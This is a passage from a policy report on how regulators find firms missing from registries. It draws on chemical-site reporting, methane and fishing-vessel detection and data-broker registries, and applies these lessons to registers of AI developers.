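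A site that never sent the form did not get a risk rating or an inspection, and the department had no record that anything was missing. Wulf (2013), the programme's director, told Congress in *Statement for the Record* that the department, like many other regulators, had to be able to count on sites to report. Wulf also said that, from 2008, officials had tried to find non-filers by working with New York and New Jersey, exchanging data with the EPA, looking for industries that had sent in fewer forms than expected and opening an anonymous tip line. These efforts found only a few non-filers, and the department dropped several that took a lot of staff time in favour of other work.

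That decision was reasonable given the evidence at the time, since officials had few inspectors and thousands of known high-risk sites to deal with. But the search may have found little because it was done poorly. The department had obtained some EPA data in late 2008 and found it hard to compare with its own because the two agencies classified things differently. West later appeared in the EPA's records because of its ammonia, so a careful comparison shortly before the explosion should have found it.

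### Why the Texas lists did not match

After the explosion, members of Congress asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes, how many sites had ammonium nitrate. GAO could not give a national total. Its report *Chemical Safety* (2014) found that 1,345 sites in 47 states had reported having the chemical to DHS by August 2013, and that other sites certainly had it.

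In Texas, GAO compared the DHS list with two state lists. Together they contained 189 sites with ammonium nitrate, of which 52 had filed with DHS and only 17 were on all three lists. In Alabama, GAO found 91 sites on two lists:

| Alabama sites | Number |
|---|---|
| On both lists | 37 |
| On the DHS list only | 34 |
| On the state list only | 20 |
| Total | 91 |

A site could correctly be on one list and not another because the lists had different purposes and thresholds, so the 137 sites in Texas had not necessarily broken the federal rule. Federal emergency-planning law generally required a report to the state at 10,000 pounds, while the Texas State Chemist registered sellers with any amount. DHS excused farms, and the emergency-planning law excused shops selling fertilizer to its final users.

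Officials could fail to recognise that two lists covered the same site. Different employees might fill in the forms, using different company names or addresses. One form might describe a single warehouse and another the whole property, or the firm might have changed its name between reports. DHS wrote to 106 Texas sites that appeared in state records but not its own, and many replied that they had no ammonium nitrate or did not meet the reporting criteria.

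GAO had trouble obtaining the lists. It asked four states that use a lot of the fertilizer for their data, and only Texas and Alabama provided it. Missouri and Tennessee, which together used about twice as much, would answer only written requests about named sites, and GAO could not name the sites because it had no complete list. Nor could GAO have reliably estimated the number of missing sites from the overlaps between the lists, because each list had different rules on who must report.

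### Wrong reports from sites on the list

A site that reports can still mislead the regulator. By 2015, about 37,000 sites had sent DHS a form, and the department had rated about 2,900 of them high-risk. GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2015) checked one figure behind those ratings, the distance at which a gas cloud could still kill or seriously injure people. Sites with toxic chemicals had to report this distance.

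GAO took a random sample of 475 sites from the whole list and recalculated the distance for those with toxic chemicals. It estimated that at least 44% of such sites had given a wrong distance. That figure is cautious, because GAO divided the low end of one estimate by the low end of another:

| Sites | Best estimate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| With a toxic-release chemical | 7,749 | 6,409 to 9,092 |
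| Gave a wrong distance | 4,173 | 2,798 to 5,822 |
| Gave too short a distance | 2,384 | 1,213 to 4,129 |

The best estimates put the share with a wrong distance at about 54%. One site with more than 200,000 pounds of anhydrous ammonia had reported 0.9 miles when the correct figure was at least 2.4. The area inside a circle grows with the square of its radius, so the true danger zone was about seven times as large:

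(2.4 / 0.9)² ≈ 7.1

Many of these mistakes may have been honest. DHS told sites to use an EPA calculator but to leave out walls, drains and other barriers that might contain a leak, even though the EPA allowed sites to include them. Most of the errors probably did not affect a site's rating, because DHS also considered other factors. DHS found one site in the sample that it might have put in the wrong category. From that case, GAO estimated that 85 high-risk sites could be in the wrong category, with a confidence interval from 2 to 543.

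GAO could find these errors because the sites had also reported their chemicals and quantities. DHS could then correct them without visiting every site. In October 2016 it introduced a new form and used its own software to calculate the danger zone from the answers, and it picked out 158 sites for reassessment. Officials could do the same with AI developers that report a model's parameters and training tokens as well as its total compute, because they could recalculate the total with the usual formula and spot a large mistake. DHS could not have found West this way, because West had sent it no figures.

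### The search for non-filers

After the explosion, DHS tried again to find non-filers with the EPA's data. Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a federal research centre, compared the two agencies' lists by name, address, coordinates, identification number and owner, and scored how likely two entries were to be the same site. DHS then wrote to about 3,300 sites that seemed to be missing from its own list:

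| Result of the letter | Sites |
|---|---|
| Had already filed | 1,571 |
| Had to file | 1,056 |
| Said that the rule did not cover them | 361 |
| Other, including closed or sold sites and 61 that did not reply | 374 |

Nearly half the letters went to sites that had already complied, partly because officials had to compare spreadsheets by hand. But the search also found 1,056 sites that had not complied. First-time filings rose from about 630 a year in 2010 to 2012 to about 1,050 a year from 2013 to April 2015. Those 1,056 sites probably account for the whole increase, so the disaster by itself seems to have persuaded few non-filers to come forward.

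Most of the newly found sites were not very dangerous. By April 2015, DHS had rated only 24 of them high-risk, or 2.3%, compared with about 8% of all the sites that had filed. Even if it gave that rating to the 44 others it was still assessing, the share would be 6.4%. The department had missed a larger share of all sites than of high-risk ones, as defenders of short AI lists would expect.

That result applies only to sites already on the EPA's list. The list does not cover ammonium nitrate, so the comparison could not find a store that held ammonium nitrate but no ammonia. Sites that report to no agency could also be more dangerous than those that overlooked one form.

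DHS asked all 50 states for lists of chemical sites, and 14 had responded by April 2015. Anderson (2019), in *Key GAO Findings and Recommendations (2012-2019)*, told a Senate roundtable that officials had 43 lists from 34 states under review by June 2018. Anderson also confirmed that the department had found about 1,000 additional sites by comparing its data with other agencies' data. Between fiscal year 2015 and August 2018, DHS issued only five orders with final penalties, totalling less than $39,000, and only two involved failing to send in the first form.

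The government did more to fix the scattered records than to fix the rules on ammonium nitrate. By August 2015, officials had combined more than 300,000 records from several agencies in one EPA database. The EPA decided not to add ammonium nitrate to its own list, and in April 2026 the workplace regulator was still reviewing its priorities for new rules, according to GAO. A store like the one in West would now be easier to find, but the main federal accident-prevention rules still would not cover ammonium nitrate, the chemical that exploded there.

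### The programme ends in 2023

The programme's authority was temporary, and Congress had to renew it. In July 2023 the House passed a two-year renewal by 409 votes to 1, but Senator Rand Paul blocked quick passage in the Senate, as Axios' *So long CFATS for now* (2023) reported. The authority expired on 28 July, and sites no longer had to report.

Four months after the programme lapsed, Murray (2023) wrote in *Resilience in a Time of Uncertainty* that the government no longer had an accurate national picture of where dangerous chemicals were. Murray led chemical security at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the part of DHS that had run the programme. CISA estimated that at least 200 more sites had acquired such chemicals since the lapse. That is about 600 a year, close to the rate at which new sites had filed before the West explosion. At the same pace, the total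 would have reached about 2,000 by December 2026, but officials cannot check this because sites no longer have to report to them.

The programme has not returned. GAO's *Chemical Security*, published in September 2026, reports that CISA has no means of collecting the information it would need to identify high-risk sites. When GAO asked for the old inspection and enforcement data, CISA no longer had it in a form that auditors could readily review. The number of staff working directly on chemical security fell from 214 to 52 between fiscal years 2024 and 2025. CISA still offers voluntary help but has cut most of its on-site assessments. Even before those cuts, voluntary help was unlikely to reach owners who did not know they had a problem.

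### How far the comparison with AI goes

The store in West most closely resembles a small AI developer that is covered by a rule but has nobody assigned to read it, such as a start-up just above the EU's lower threshold that has never calculated its compute. Like the store, such a firm could openly advertise its product and deal with other government offices, yet still be unknown to the one it should have reported to.

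A simpler procedure may not help much. In 2014 Congress created a faster way for lower-tier chemical sites to get their security plans approved, partly to help small companies without compliance staff. By June 2018, only 18 of 3,152 eligible sites had used it. Officials thought it had come too late, after most sites had already submitted ordinary plans, and that some owners found its fixed requirements too strict. Others may not have wanted to give up the initial inspection, which gave them useful advice. If lawmakers want a simpler procedure for small AI developers, they should have it ready when the duty begins.

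The comparison is weaker for finding non-filers. The fertilizer in West was a physical stock in a fixed place. Suppliers had to deliver it, neighbours could see the building, and a survey for an insurer had found exposed 440-volt wiring there in 2007. An inspector with the address could have measured the pile. A developer, by contrast, can rent chips in another country for a few weeks, then keep the finished model on a small drive and easily copy it without removing the original.

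DHS could also use lists that other agencies had kept for years. AI regulators have fewer such lists. Cloud companies know who rents large numbers of chips, and model hubs record which accounts upload models. But a cloud customer may have nothing to do with AI, and an uploader may use a false name.

A lapse like the one in 2023 would probably damage an AI register more than one of chemical sites. Most of the 3,200 sites that DHS last rated high-risk are probably still at the same addresses, so officials could find many of them if they recovered the list. A list of leading AI developers from July 2023 would not have included DeepSeek, which its founder set up that month.

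## Methane and fishing: what outside measurement found beyond the reporters

Homeland Security looked for missing chemical sites by comparing its list with other agencies' lists, so it could not find sites missing from every list. Scientists who study methane leaks and fishing fleets have a better method. Gas sensors can detect leaks, and radar satellites can detect ships, whether or not the owners report them. Researchers can then compare these detections with official records to estimate how much the records leave out.

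### The 25,000-tonne threshold

Under the US Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program, large industrial sites must report to the EPA if they emit at least 25,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent a year, as J. J. Keller's *EPA extends 2025 GHG reporting deadline* (2026) explains. This unit expresses other gases as the amount of carbon dioxide that would cause the same warming. The EPA counts a tonne of methane as 28 tonnes of carbon dioxide, so a site that emits only methane reaches the threshold at:

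25,000 / 28 ≈ 893 tonnes of methane a year, or about 102 kilograms an hour

Very few single wells leak that much. But the program counts all of a company's wells in one geological basin as a single facility, so a company with thousands of wells there has to report, while a family firm with five usually does not.

About 8,200 large emitters report to the EPA each year (Chemnick, 2026, *EPA delays greenhouse gas reporting requirement*). The EPA uses their data in its national inventory, which is meant to cover small sources too. It estimates emissions from many of these small sources by multiplying the number of wells or pieces of equipment by a standard emission rate, so the inventory can be wrong even if every large emitter reports honestly.

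### Small wells, measured from outside

Omara, Zavala-Araiza and colleagues (2022), in *Methane emissions from US low production oil and natural gas well sites*, estimated how much methane comes from sites that produce no more than 15 barrels of oil a day, or the equivalent in gas. Most of these sites are old, and more than half produce two barrels a day or less. The researchers worked for the Environmental Defense Fund, an advocacy group, and combined measurements from 240 sites in several regions. The measuring teams had worked downwind of the wells, so they did not need permission, and the owners did not know they were coming.

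The team then applied the results to all 565,000 low-producing sites in the country, allowing for the fact that the sample had too many of the more productive ones. They estimated that an average site emits 0.8 kilograms an hour, which gives a national total of:

565,000 sites × 0.8 kg × 8,760 hours ≈ 4 million tonnes a year

The 95% confidence interval runs from 3 to 6 million tonnes. The EPA's estimate for all American well sites, large and small, was only 3.4 million. Low-producing sites were 81% of well sites and produced 5.6% of oil and gas in 2019, but they emitted about 54% of well-site methane (interval 37% to 75%). They therefore emitted about 20 times as much methane per barrel as the larger sites.

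The average small site emits less than a large one, but not much less, because many leaks have little to do with how much oil or gas a well produces. Gas escapes from a rusty tank or a loose valve whether the well yields two barrels a day or two hundred, and owners have less reason to repair a well that earns little. A threshold based on output would exempt most of these sites on the assumption that emissions fall with production.

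Omara and colleagues found that large companies own most of the low-producing sites. About 77% of the sites belong to 770 operators with more than 100 each, while about 6,100 operators, just over half the total, own five or fewer each. At the average emission rate, a company reaches the reporting threshold with about 127 such sites in one basin, so many of the neglected wells probably belong to companies that already report. If so, much of the missing methane must be emissions that the reports and the inventory underestimate, rather than emissions from companies unknown to the EPA.

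In *Quantifying Methane Emissions from Oil Fields in the Central Valley of CA*, Finnegan, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) measured gas escaping from 172 wells in two oil fields near Bakersfield, California. They estimated that the fields' 2,064 active wells release 9,370 tonnes of methane a year through the wellhead. Companies had reported 61 tonnes from this source in 2023 for the entire San Joaquin Basin, which includes both fields. One sampled well, which the team visited six times over ten months, emitted nearly as much as the whole basin's reported total.

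An industry formula based on oil output gives about 1,030 tonnes for the two fields. That is far below the measured figure but still 17 times what companies reported for the whole basin, so poor emission formulas are unlikely to be the only cause of the gap between measured and reported emissions. Finnegan and colleagues don't distinguish between methane emitted by companies below the reporting threshold and methane that reporting companies left out.

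### Many small leaks or a few large ones

The same studies also support concentrating on the largest emitters. Omara and colleagues estimate that the highest-emitting 5% of low-producing sites emit about half of the group's methane. In the Californian fields, 5.7% of wells emitted half of the methane. Most wells that emitted heavily on the first visit still did on the last, so an inspector who found one could expect a repair to make a lasting difference.

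Inspectors could also find many of them without measuring anything. Wells with an open pipe at the top emitted about 100 times as much as wells connected to a gas-collection system, and the team could tell the two kinds apart from a drone. An estimated 41% of the wells had no such system, and those wells emitted 98.5% of the gas.

Yet even the highest-emitting small sites mostly fall below the reporting threshold. Five percent of the 565,000 sites is about 28,000, and if those emit 2 million tonnes in total, they average about 8 kilograms an hour each, less than a tenth of the threshold for a single facility. *Small emission sources in aggregate disproportionately account for a large majority* (Williams, Omara and colleagues, 2025) extended the analysis to compressor stations and processing plants, using 1,901 measurements. It estimates that 70% of all methane from American oil and gas production,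 processing and transport comes from facilities that emit less than 100 kilograms an hour, the rate the EPA uses to define a "super-emitter" event.

Aerial surveys attribute a larger share of emissions to the largest leaks. *US oil and gas system emissions from nearly one million aerial site measurements*, a Stanford-led study, covers six regions that produce about half of the country's onshore oil and 29% of its gas. It estimates that emissions there are about three times the official figure. In most of the surveys, fewer than 2% of well sites accounted for more than half of well-site methane.

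The two methods have opposite weaknesses. Aircraft miss small leaks, so the Stanford team had to simulate them. Some satellites detect only leaks above about 200 kilograms an hour, and by the estimate of Williams, Omara and colleagues, 80% of the methane comes from facilities below that. Ground teams can measure tiny leaks but visit too few places to find the rarest large ones. In the Permian Basin of Texas and New Mexico, Omara and colleagues linked plumes of 50 to 800 kilograms an hour to about 0.05% of the low-producing sites. If leaks of that size were equally rare everywhere, a random sample of 240 sites would have only an 11% chance of including one:

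1 − (1 − 0.0005)²⁴⁰ ≈ 0.11

The top 5% of the sample contained only 12 sites, so the share of emissions from such sites could be anywhere from 20% to 80%. The evidence that small sites emit far more than would be expected from their output is much stronger than the evidence for any exact split between the worst sites and the rest.

### The reporting program in 2026

The EPA now wants to end most of this reporting. In September 2025, EPA's *Reconsideration of the Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program* proposed to drop the requirement for most industries and suspend it for most oil and gas operations until reporting year 2034. EPA's *Extending the Reporting Deadline Under the Greenhouse Gas Reporting Rule for 2025* (2026) then moved the deadline for the 2025 reports from 31 March to 30 October 2026. Chemnick notes that the agency expected to have finalized the proposal by the new deadline.

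*Inside the Struggle to Dismantle America's Greenhouse Gas Data* (Santarsiero, 2026) describes oil and gas companies trying to weaken the methane rules while saving the federal greenhouse gas data program, which they rely on. *The University of Maryland steps up to develop a U.S. Greenhouse Gas* (Lyon, 2026) reports that the university compiled a national inventory because the EPA had failed to release its own two years in a row.

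Sensors can't fully replace the reports. A downwind measurement gives a site's total emissions but usually doesn't show which piece of equipment is leaking. Finnegan and colleagues showed that the official figure was about 150 times too low, but they could make that comparison only because companies had filed a figure. If the reports stop, scientists can still measure the methane but can no longer check what companies say about it.

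### Fishing vessels that don't broadcast

Large ships broadcast their identity and position by radio through the automatic identification system (AIS), which helps them avoid collisions. Anyone with a receiver can pick up the signal, and satellites collect it far from land. Researchers have used AIS data to map the world's fishing. However, the rules on who must carry a transmitter vary by country, vessel size and activity, and a captain can switch the transmitter off.

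Paolo, Kroodsma and colleagues (2024), in *Satellite mapping reveals extensive industrial activity at sea*, compared these broadcasts with radar images of coastal waters taken by European satellites from 2017 to 2021. Radar works at night and through cloud, and a metal hull reflects it whether or not the ship is transmitting. The study had four main steps:

1. A program searched the images for spots much brighter than the surrounding sea.
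2. A neural network removed false detections and estimated each vessel's length.
3. The researchers used 53 billion AIS positions to work out where each broadcasting ship probably was when the satellite passed, and matched ships to radar detections by place and length.
4. A second network judged whether each vessel was fishing, from its length and surroundings, such as the water depth and the distance to port.

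The area the satellites covered held an average of about 63,300 vessels at any moment, and nearly half were fishing. Between 72% and 76% of the industrial fishing vessels did not appear in public tracking data, compared with 21% to 30% of other vessels, such as cargo ships and tankers. Many of the untracked fishing vessels were around South Asia, Southeast Asia and the northern and western coasts of Africa.

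The ships that broadcast were not typical of the rest, so their data gave a misleading picture of both how much fishing took place and where. On AIS data alone, Europe and Asia seemed to fish about equally, but Asia had 70% of the fishing vessels that radar detected. The densest fishing in the world from 2017 to 2019 was off the western side of the Korean Peninsula, where earlier maps showed little. It peaked each May, when China bans fishing in its own waters.

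A vessel missing from public data may be operating legally. It may be exempt from carrying an AIS transmitter, or its government may track it through a private system. In some crowded Asian waters, satellites receive AIS signals poorly, so a ship may broadcast without appearing on the map. Paolo and colleagues therefore measured how much fishing was missing from public data, not how much was illegal.

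The radar study also counted vessels, not their catch. A 20-metre boat catches much less than an 80-metre trawler, so the untracked three-quarters of the fleet may take well under three-quarters of the catch. But the radar misses most boats shorter than 15 metres, and these rarely carry transmitters, so the untracked share of all fishing boats is probably above three-quarters.

Fishing, like methane, is concentrated. Half of all vessel activity took place in less than 3% of the map squares, so a coastguard with one patrol plane would know where to send it. Large untracked fleets are also not found everywhere. Paolo and colleagues cite estimates that 60% to 90% of fishing vessels far from shore use AIS. *Revealing the global longline fleet with satellite radar* reports no sign of a large untracked fleet in the parts of French Polynesian, Kiribati and northern Réunion waters that its researchers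 checked.

### What could do the same job for AI

Nobody has an instrument that detects AI models the way radar detects ships. A leaking well gives off gas and a ship reflects radar even if the owner would prefer otherwise, but a model running on a private computer gives almost no outward sign of what it is. The nearest substitutes are traces that developers leave when they buy equipment, use power, publish a model or cause harm:

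| Signal | What it could reveal | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Chip sales | Companies that are building large clusters | Developers that rent, buy second-hand or need only a few chips |
| Electricity use | Large data centres, including unannounced ones | Small training runs, and what the chips in a large centre are doing |
| Hub downloads | Published models and how popular they are | Private models and copies that people share elsewhere |
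| Incident reports | Harm from any developer's model | Harm that nobody notices or can trace to a model |

Data on chip sales and electricity use would be most useful for finding well-funded start-ups that have published nothing. DeepSeek's 2,048 chips probably drew about 3 megawatts, assuming 1.4 kilowatts each with servers and cooling. A power company would notice a new customer of that size, though it might not know that the customer was training a model. If DeepSeek had rented space in a data centre a hundred times larger, only the centre's owner could have separated DeepSeek's electricity use from the total.

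Neither signal would help detect fine-tuners. The $30 fine-tuning run in the EU example would take about 34 chip-hours at the speed DeepSeek achieved and use about 50 kilowatt-hours of electricity, less than an average American home uses in two days. Even if every cloud company had to identify its customers, such a run would be hard to pick out from millions of ordinary jobs.

Hub downloads cover many of these small developers, and officials can examine the models themselves. But a hub is more like AIS than radar, because it includes only the models that developers choose to upload, and the developers with the best reasons to hide are the least likely to upload theirs.

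Incident reports are the closest equivalent to the methane studies because they start from the harm, whatever the developer's size. Methane leaks did not shrink in proportion to output, which is a reason not to assume that AI harm shrinks in proportion to compute. The deepfake models described earlier, for example, took almost no compute and were made to imitate real people. Size may matter much more for hacking, since the strongest models still do best on difficult attacks.

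Officials could test this by taking a random sample of confirmed break-ins in which attackers used AI and asking investigators to identify the model used in each. With 240 cases, as many as in the sample of wells, they could estimate the share that involved altered or little-known models to within about 6 percentage points. Their estimate of those models' share of the damage would be much less certain if a few attacks caused most of it.

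Investigators would also fail to identify the model in many cases, more often when it was open-weight, because an attacker who runs such a model at home can delete everything, while a company that runs a closed model can keep logs of what its customers do. Unless the researchers reported the unidentified cases separately, the share of harm attributed to the largest labs would be too high, much as Europe's apparent share of the world's fishing was.

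## Data-broker registries: what comparing several lists reveals

Even where no sensor exists, researchers can estimate how many firms are missing from an official list by comparing it with a second list. Data brokers, which trade in personal information about people they have no direct dealings with, are a useful test case because several American states keep separate lists of them. One broker, SalesIntel, offers more than 200 million professional contacts and 54 million mobile phone numbers, according to *In the Matter of SalesIntel Research, Inc* (2026), a decision by California's privacy agency, CalPrivacy.

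### Four states, four lists

The federal government has no legal definition of a data broker, according to CyberScoop's *Many data brokers aren't registering across state lines, privacy groups say*, so states have written their own. Vermont's registry dates from 2019, and California, Texas and Oregon now have one too. New Jersey has passed a similar law but has delayed registration until spring, according to Law360's *NJ Delays Registry Aspect Of Newly Enacted Data Broker Law*.

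These registries cover much smaller firms than the American AI laws do. Oregon and Vermont have no minimum size. California exempts a firm only if it has less than $25 million in revenue, handles data on fewer than 100,000 Californians and earns less than half its revenue from selling that data. A two-person firm that sells a list of 100,000 Californians would therefore have to register.

Registration has also been cheap in most of these states. In 2025 it cost $100 in Vermont, $300 in Texas and $600 in Oregon, but $6,600 in California, according to Malwarebytes' *Many data brokers are failing to register with state consumer protection agencies* (2025). California's fee is now $6,000 and will rise to $9,500 in January 2027, according to WilmerHale's *California Data Broker Updates* (2026). Vermont is raising its fee to $900 and requiring brokers to buy a $20,000 surety bond (a financial guarantee),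 according to Fox Rothschild's *Vermont Amends Its Data Broker Law* (2026).

All four states depend on brokers to come forward.

### The 2025 comparison

Two nonprofit groups, the Privacy Rights Clearinghouse and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), compared the lists in April 2025. They copied the four current registries and an older Californian one that the state's attorney general had kept. A program then looked for the same broker on different lists by comparing business names, email addresses and web domains, and staff checked the resulting names by hand. Privacy Rights Clearinghouse and EFF's *Analysis Report of Data Broker Registration Gaps* (2025) gives a total of 750 separate brokers:

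| State | Brokers on its list | Brokers found only on other lists |
|---|---|---|
| Vermont | 441, including expired entries | 309 |
| California | 459 | 291 |
| Oregon | 275 | 475 |
| Texas | 226 | 524 |

The last column greatly overstates how many firms were breaking the law. Vermont's list includes expired registrations, some from 2019, and the 750 also include brokers known only from California's old list. The groups named all 291 brokers missing from California's current list and said where each had registered. Only 37 were on the Texas or Oregon lists. The other 254 appear only in Vermont's records or California's old ones, and some may have closed or stopped selling data.

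The states' laws also differ. California, Texas and Oregon exclude companies covered by two federal laws on credit reports and financial privacy, but Vermont does not. The brokers found only in Vermont's registry include the Credit Bureau of Council Bluffs and several background-check firms. A broker that sells only Texans' data does not have to register in California. In *Why Are Hundreds of Data Brokers not Registering with States?*, the Privacy Rights Clearinghouse acknowledges that the comparison does not prove that any particular firm broke the law and cannot identify brokers that have never registered anywhere.

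### Fines and new registrations in California

Some of the 291 had indeed failed to register. CalPrivacy can fine an unregistered broker $200 a day, and in November 2025 it set up a strike force to find such brokers, according to Inside Privacy's *CalPrivacy Announces $45,000 Fine Against Data Broker for Delete Act Violations*. The next month it ordered S&P Global, a large financial data company, to pay $62,600 for going unregistered for 313 days. JD Supra's *CalPrivacy's Latest Data Broker Crackdown* reports that the company had believed it was registered. In August 2026 the agency fined the marketing company Cybba $52,400 and SalesIntel $36,400.

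CalPrivacy's *Board decisions* page names nine firms in cases under the state's data-broker law between November 2025 and August 2026. S&P Global, Cybba and SalesIntel were among the 291, and a fourth firm, Datamasters, probably was too, under the name David Rickenbacher. CalPrivacy has not said whether it used the comparison. It could have found these four without other states' data, because all of them were on California's own old list and officials could have checked which past registrants had not come back. The other five were either on California's current list by April 2025 or on none of the lists the groups compared.

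California's list has grown since then. It had 459 brokers in April 2025 and more than 540 by December, according to PPC Land's *California's DROP platform hits 242,000 sign-ups in its first 8 weeks*. CalPrivacy's *DROP FAQ* (2026) gives a count of over 650 in October 2026. Bloomberg Government's *California Privacy Agency Sees Surge in Data Broker Sign-Ups* (2026) links part of the rise to the strike force.

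Enforcement is unlikely to be the only cause, because the Texas list grew even faster. It went from 226 brokers to 419 by August 2026, according to the nonprofit Texas Appleseed (2026). Texas had widened its definition of a data broker in September 2025 (Privacy World, *Texas Legislature Amends Data Broker Law to Broaden Definition*, 2025).

The fines may still be too low to persuade a broker that expects to stay hidden. A full year off California's list in 2025 could cost $73,000 in fines plus the unpaid $6,600 fee. A broker that cared only about money would come out ahead by not registering if its chance of getting caught was below about 8%:

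6,600 / (73,000 + 6,600) ≈ 0.083

In Texas, where fines stop at $10,000 a year according to Privacy Rights Clearinghouse and EFF, the same calculation gives about 3%.

Besides paying a fee, registered brokers in California have had to process deletion requests from a state website, the Delete Request and Opt-out Platform (DROP), since August 2026. Residents can use it to ask every registered broker at once to delete their data, and more than 550,000 people had signed up by October. Unregistered brokers never receive these requests and can go on selling the data. In May, CalPrivacy's head of enforcement, Michael Macko, told the agency's board that he was not convinced the registry was complete and that his team was trying to measure the gap, according to Bloomberg Government's *California Privacy Agency Ratchets Up Probes Into Data Brokers* (2026).

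### Estimating how many firms are on neither list

Biologists have a method for measuring such a gap. To estimate the number of fish in a lake, they catch some, mark them and put them back. Later they catch a second batch and check what share is marked. If half are, the first catch was probably about half of all the fish.

Two lists of firms can take the place of the two catches. If the first list has n₁ firms, the second has n₂, and m firms are on both, the estimated total is:

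N = n₁ × n₂ / m

Suppose one invented list has 500 firms and another has 400, with 250 in common. The first list then includes 250 of the 400 firms on the second, or 62.5%. If it includes the same share of all firms, the total is:

500 × 400 / 250 = 800

The two lists together contain 500 + 400 − 250 = 650 different firms, which leaves about 150 of the estimated 800 on neither list. Chance alone could make the estimate of 800 wrong by about 40 in either direction.

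The 2025 comparison gives enough detail to try this on real brokers. Vermont's list is unsuitable because of its expired entries, but 22 of the brokers on the Texas list and 28 of those on Oregon's were missing from California's:

| | California and Texas | California and Oregon |
|---|---|---|
| On California's list | 459 | 459 |
| On the other state's list | 226 | 275 |
| On both | 204 | 247 |
| Estimated total | 508 | 511 |
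| Estimated number on neither | 27 | 24 |

Both pairs suggest that California's list lacked only about 50 brokers. Yet the state added more than 190 over the next 18 months. Some of those firms may be new, and others may have started selling data only recently, but the estimates were probably too low.

### How the estimate goes wrong

The method assumes that being on one list makes a firm neither more nor less likely to be on the other. This is rarely true of brokers, because a company with a lawyer who keeps up with state privacy laws will probably register everywhere it has to, while a company without one may not register at all.

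Suppose there are really 1,000 brokers, half of them careful and half careless. The first state's list includes 80% of the careful ones and 20% of the careless ones, which makes 500. The second state's includes 64% and 16%, which makes 400. If chance decides the rest, 256 careful and 16 careless brokers will be on both lists, and the estimate is:

500 × 400 / 272 ≈ 735

The estimate implies that 107 brokers are on neither list, but the true number is 372, so the estimate is 265 too low. A broker that would never register in any state has no effect on the calculation, so the estimate would be the same whether there were ten such brokers or ten thousand.

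Adding a third list may not expose the error. Oregon's list had 54% of the brokers on California's. If the first estimate was right and 27 brokers were missing from both California's and Texas's lists, Oregon's should have included about 15 of them. It had 15 brokers that were on neither of the other two. That fits the estimate very well, but all three lists could have missed the same kind of firm.

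Differences between the laws usually push the estimate the other way. In the first example, suppose that 100 of the 400 firms on the second list are exempt in the first state. They could never have been on both lists, so counting them makes the overlap look too small. Without them the estimate falls from 800 to 600:

500 × 300 / 250 = 600

The Texas lists of chemical sites had the same problem. The two errors can also partly cancel out, so a plausible total is not evidence that the lists were suitable.

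Failed matches also make the estimate too high. Oregon listed the business-information company Altrata under its own name, but Texas listed it only under the names of businesses such as BoardEx and Wealth-X, and one of the Texas entries misspells "Boardroom." If researchers missed 25 of the 250 matches in the first example, the estimate would rise from 800 to 889. Some brokers also give wrong information when they register, as CalPrivacy's enforcement staff warn in *Accuracy of Data Broker Registration Information* (2026).

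### Which AI lists are worth comparing

Two AI lists are most useful when people compiled them for different reasons and from different evidence. The obvious official pairs do badly on this test:

| Lists | Likely error in the estimate |
|---|---|
| New York's and Illinois's filings by large developers | Far too low, since the same firms must file in both |
| China's algorithm and generative AI lists | Too low, since many firms must file with both |
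| The EU's list of systemic-risk models, once published, and Epoch AI's list | Probably too low, since well-known models are likely to be on both |
| Cloud companies' largest AI customers and the makers of large models on public hubs | Possibly too high, since secretive developers rent chips but publish nothing |

If the same six developers file in New York and Illinois, the formula gives 6 × 6 / 6 = 6, however many others have ignored both laws. The pair in the last row looks more promising because renting chips and publishing a model are separate activities. A researcher could get a rough range by comparing its estimate with a lower one, such as the estimate from the EU and Epoch AI lists. But both estimates must count developers, or both must count models, above the same level of compute. A start-up that trains on its own chips and keeps its model private would still be on neither list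 in the last row.

Comparing lists works least well for fine-tuners, because many of them are individuals who upload models under invented names that appear on no second list.

### What the lists need to record

Names are not enough to match people, and they are not much better for matching companies. CalPrivacy says brokers may not be able to find somebody from a first and last name alone, so people who use DROP also give details such as an email address and phone number. DROP hashes each detail, which turns it into a scrambled code. Brokers hash their own records the same way and look for identical codes, so they learn only whose records to delete.

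A regulator and a cloud company could compare lists of AI developers in a similar way, by hashing the number each company receives when it incorporates. The cloud company would not have to hand over its whole customer list in readable form. But the privacy would be limited, because company numbers are often public and the regulator could hash them all to see which ones matched. Both sides would also have to write the numbers in the same format, since changing one character changes the entire hash.

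The lists should also record parent companies. Otherwise, if a subsidiary appears on one list and its owner on another, researchers might count them as two developers. This problem already affects counts of Chinese filings.

Models need identifiers of their own. A hash of a model's weights file would identify exact copies, wherever people posted them and whatever they called them. It would not identify a fine-tuned or compressed version, because changing a single parameter produces a different hash. Each entry for an altered model would also need its parent's identifier. If an entry for Cursor's Composer 2 had listed its parent, nobody would have needed to study the tool's network traffic to learn that the model came from Kimi K2.5.

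Each entry needs to include a date and the rule under which the developer filed. Researchers could then compare the lists as they stood on the same day and leave out developers that only one rule covers.

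## Proposals for reaching developers outside the lists

Better records would make the existing lists easier to compare, but most small developers would still not have to appear on any of them. Lawmakers could change who must report, collect information from the cloud companies and model hubs that developers use, or have officials check developers at random. The table shows which unlisted developers each proposal could reach.

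| Proposal | Exempt by design | Non-filers | New entrants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending threshold | No | No | Yes, if they plan to spend enough |
| Revenue threshold | No | No | Only after they have large sales |
| Definition based on ability | Yes, if the model is capable enough | Only if officials test the model | Yes |
| Registry that buyers check | No | Those that sell to businesses | Yes, once they sell |
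| Reports by cloud companies | No | Those that rent many chips | Yes, if they rent many chips |
| Duties on model hubs | Those that publish models | Those that publish models | Those that publish models |
| Random checks | Yes, if some list includes them | Yes, if some list includes them | Yes, if some list includes them |
| Open incident reports | After harm | After harm | After harm |

### Regulating companies by what they spend

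*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that the law should regulate large AI companies instead of individual models. Its sample text covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion developing general-purpose AI in the previous calendar year or plans to spend that much in the current one. A covered company's duties could then extend to all its risky work, including how it guards secret training methods and screens its staff.

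They expect such a threshold to need fewer updates than a compute threshold and to be easier to apply. To calculate a model's training compute, officials have to decide whether to count the computing used to produce artificial training text, or the computing used in a failed run that the developer restarted. The calculation is even harder for a model that keeps learning while people use it. A company can also run hundreds of small models together, each far below any compute threshold.

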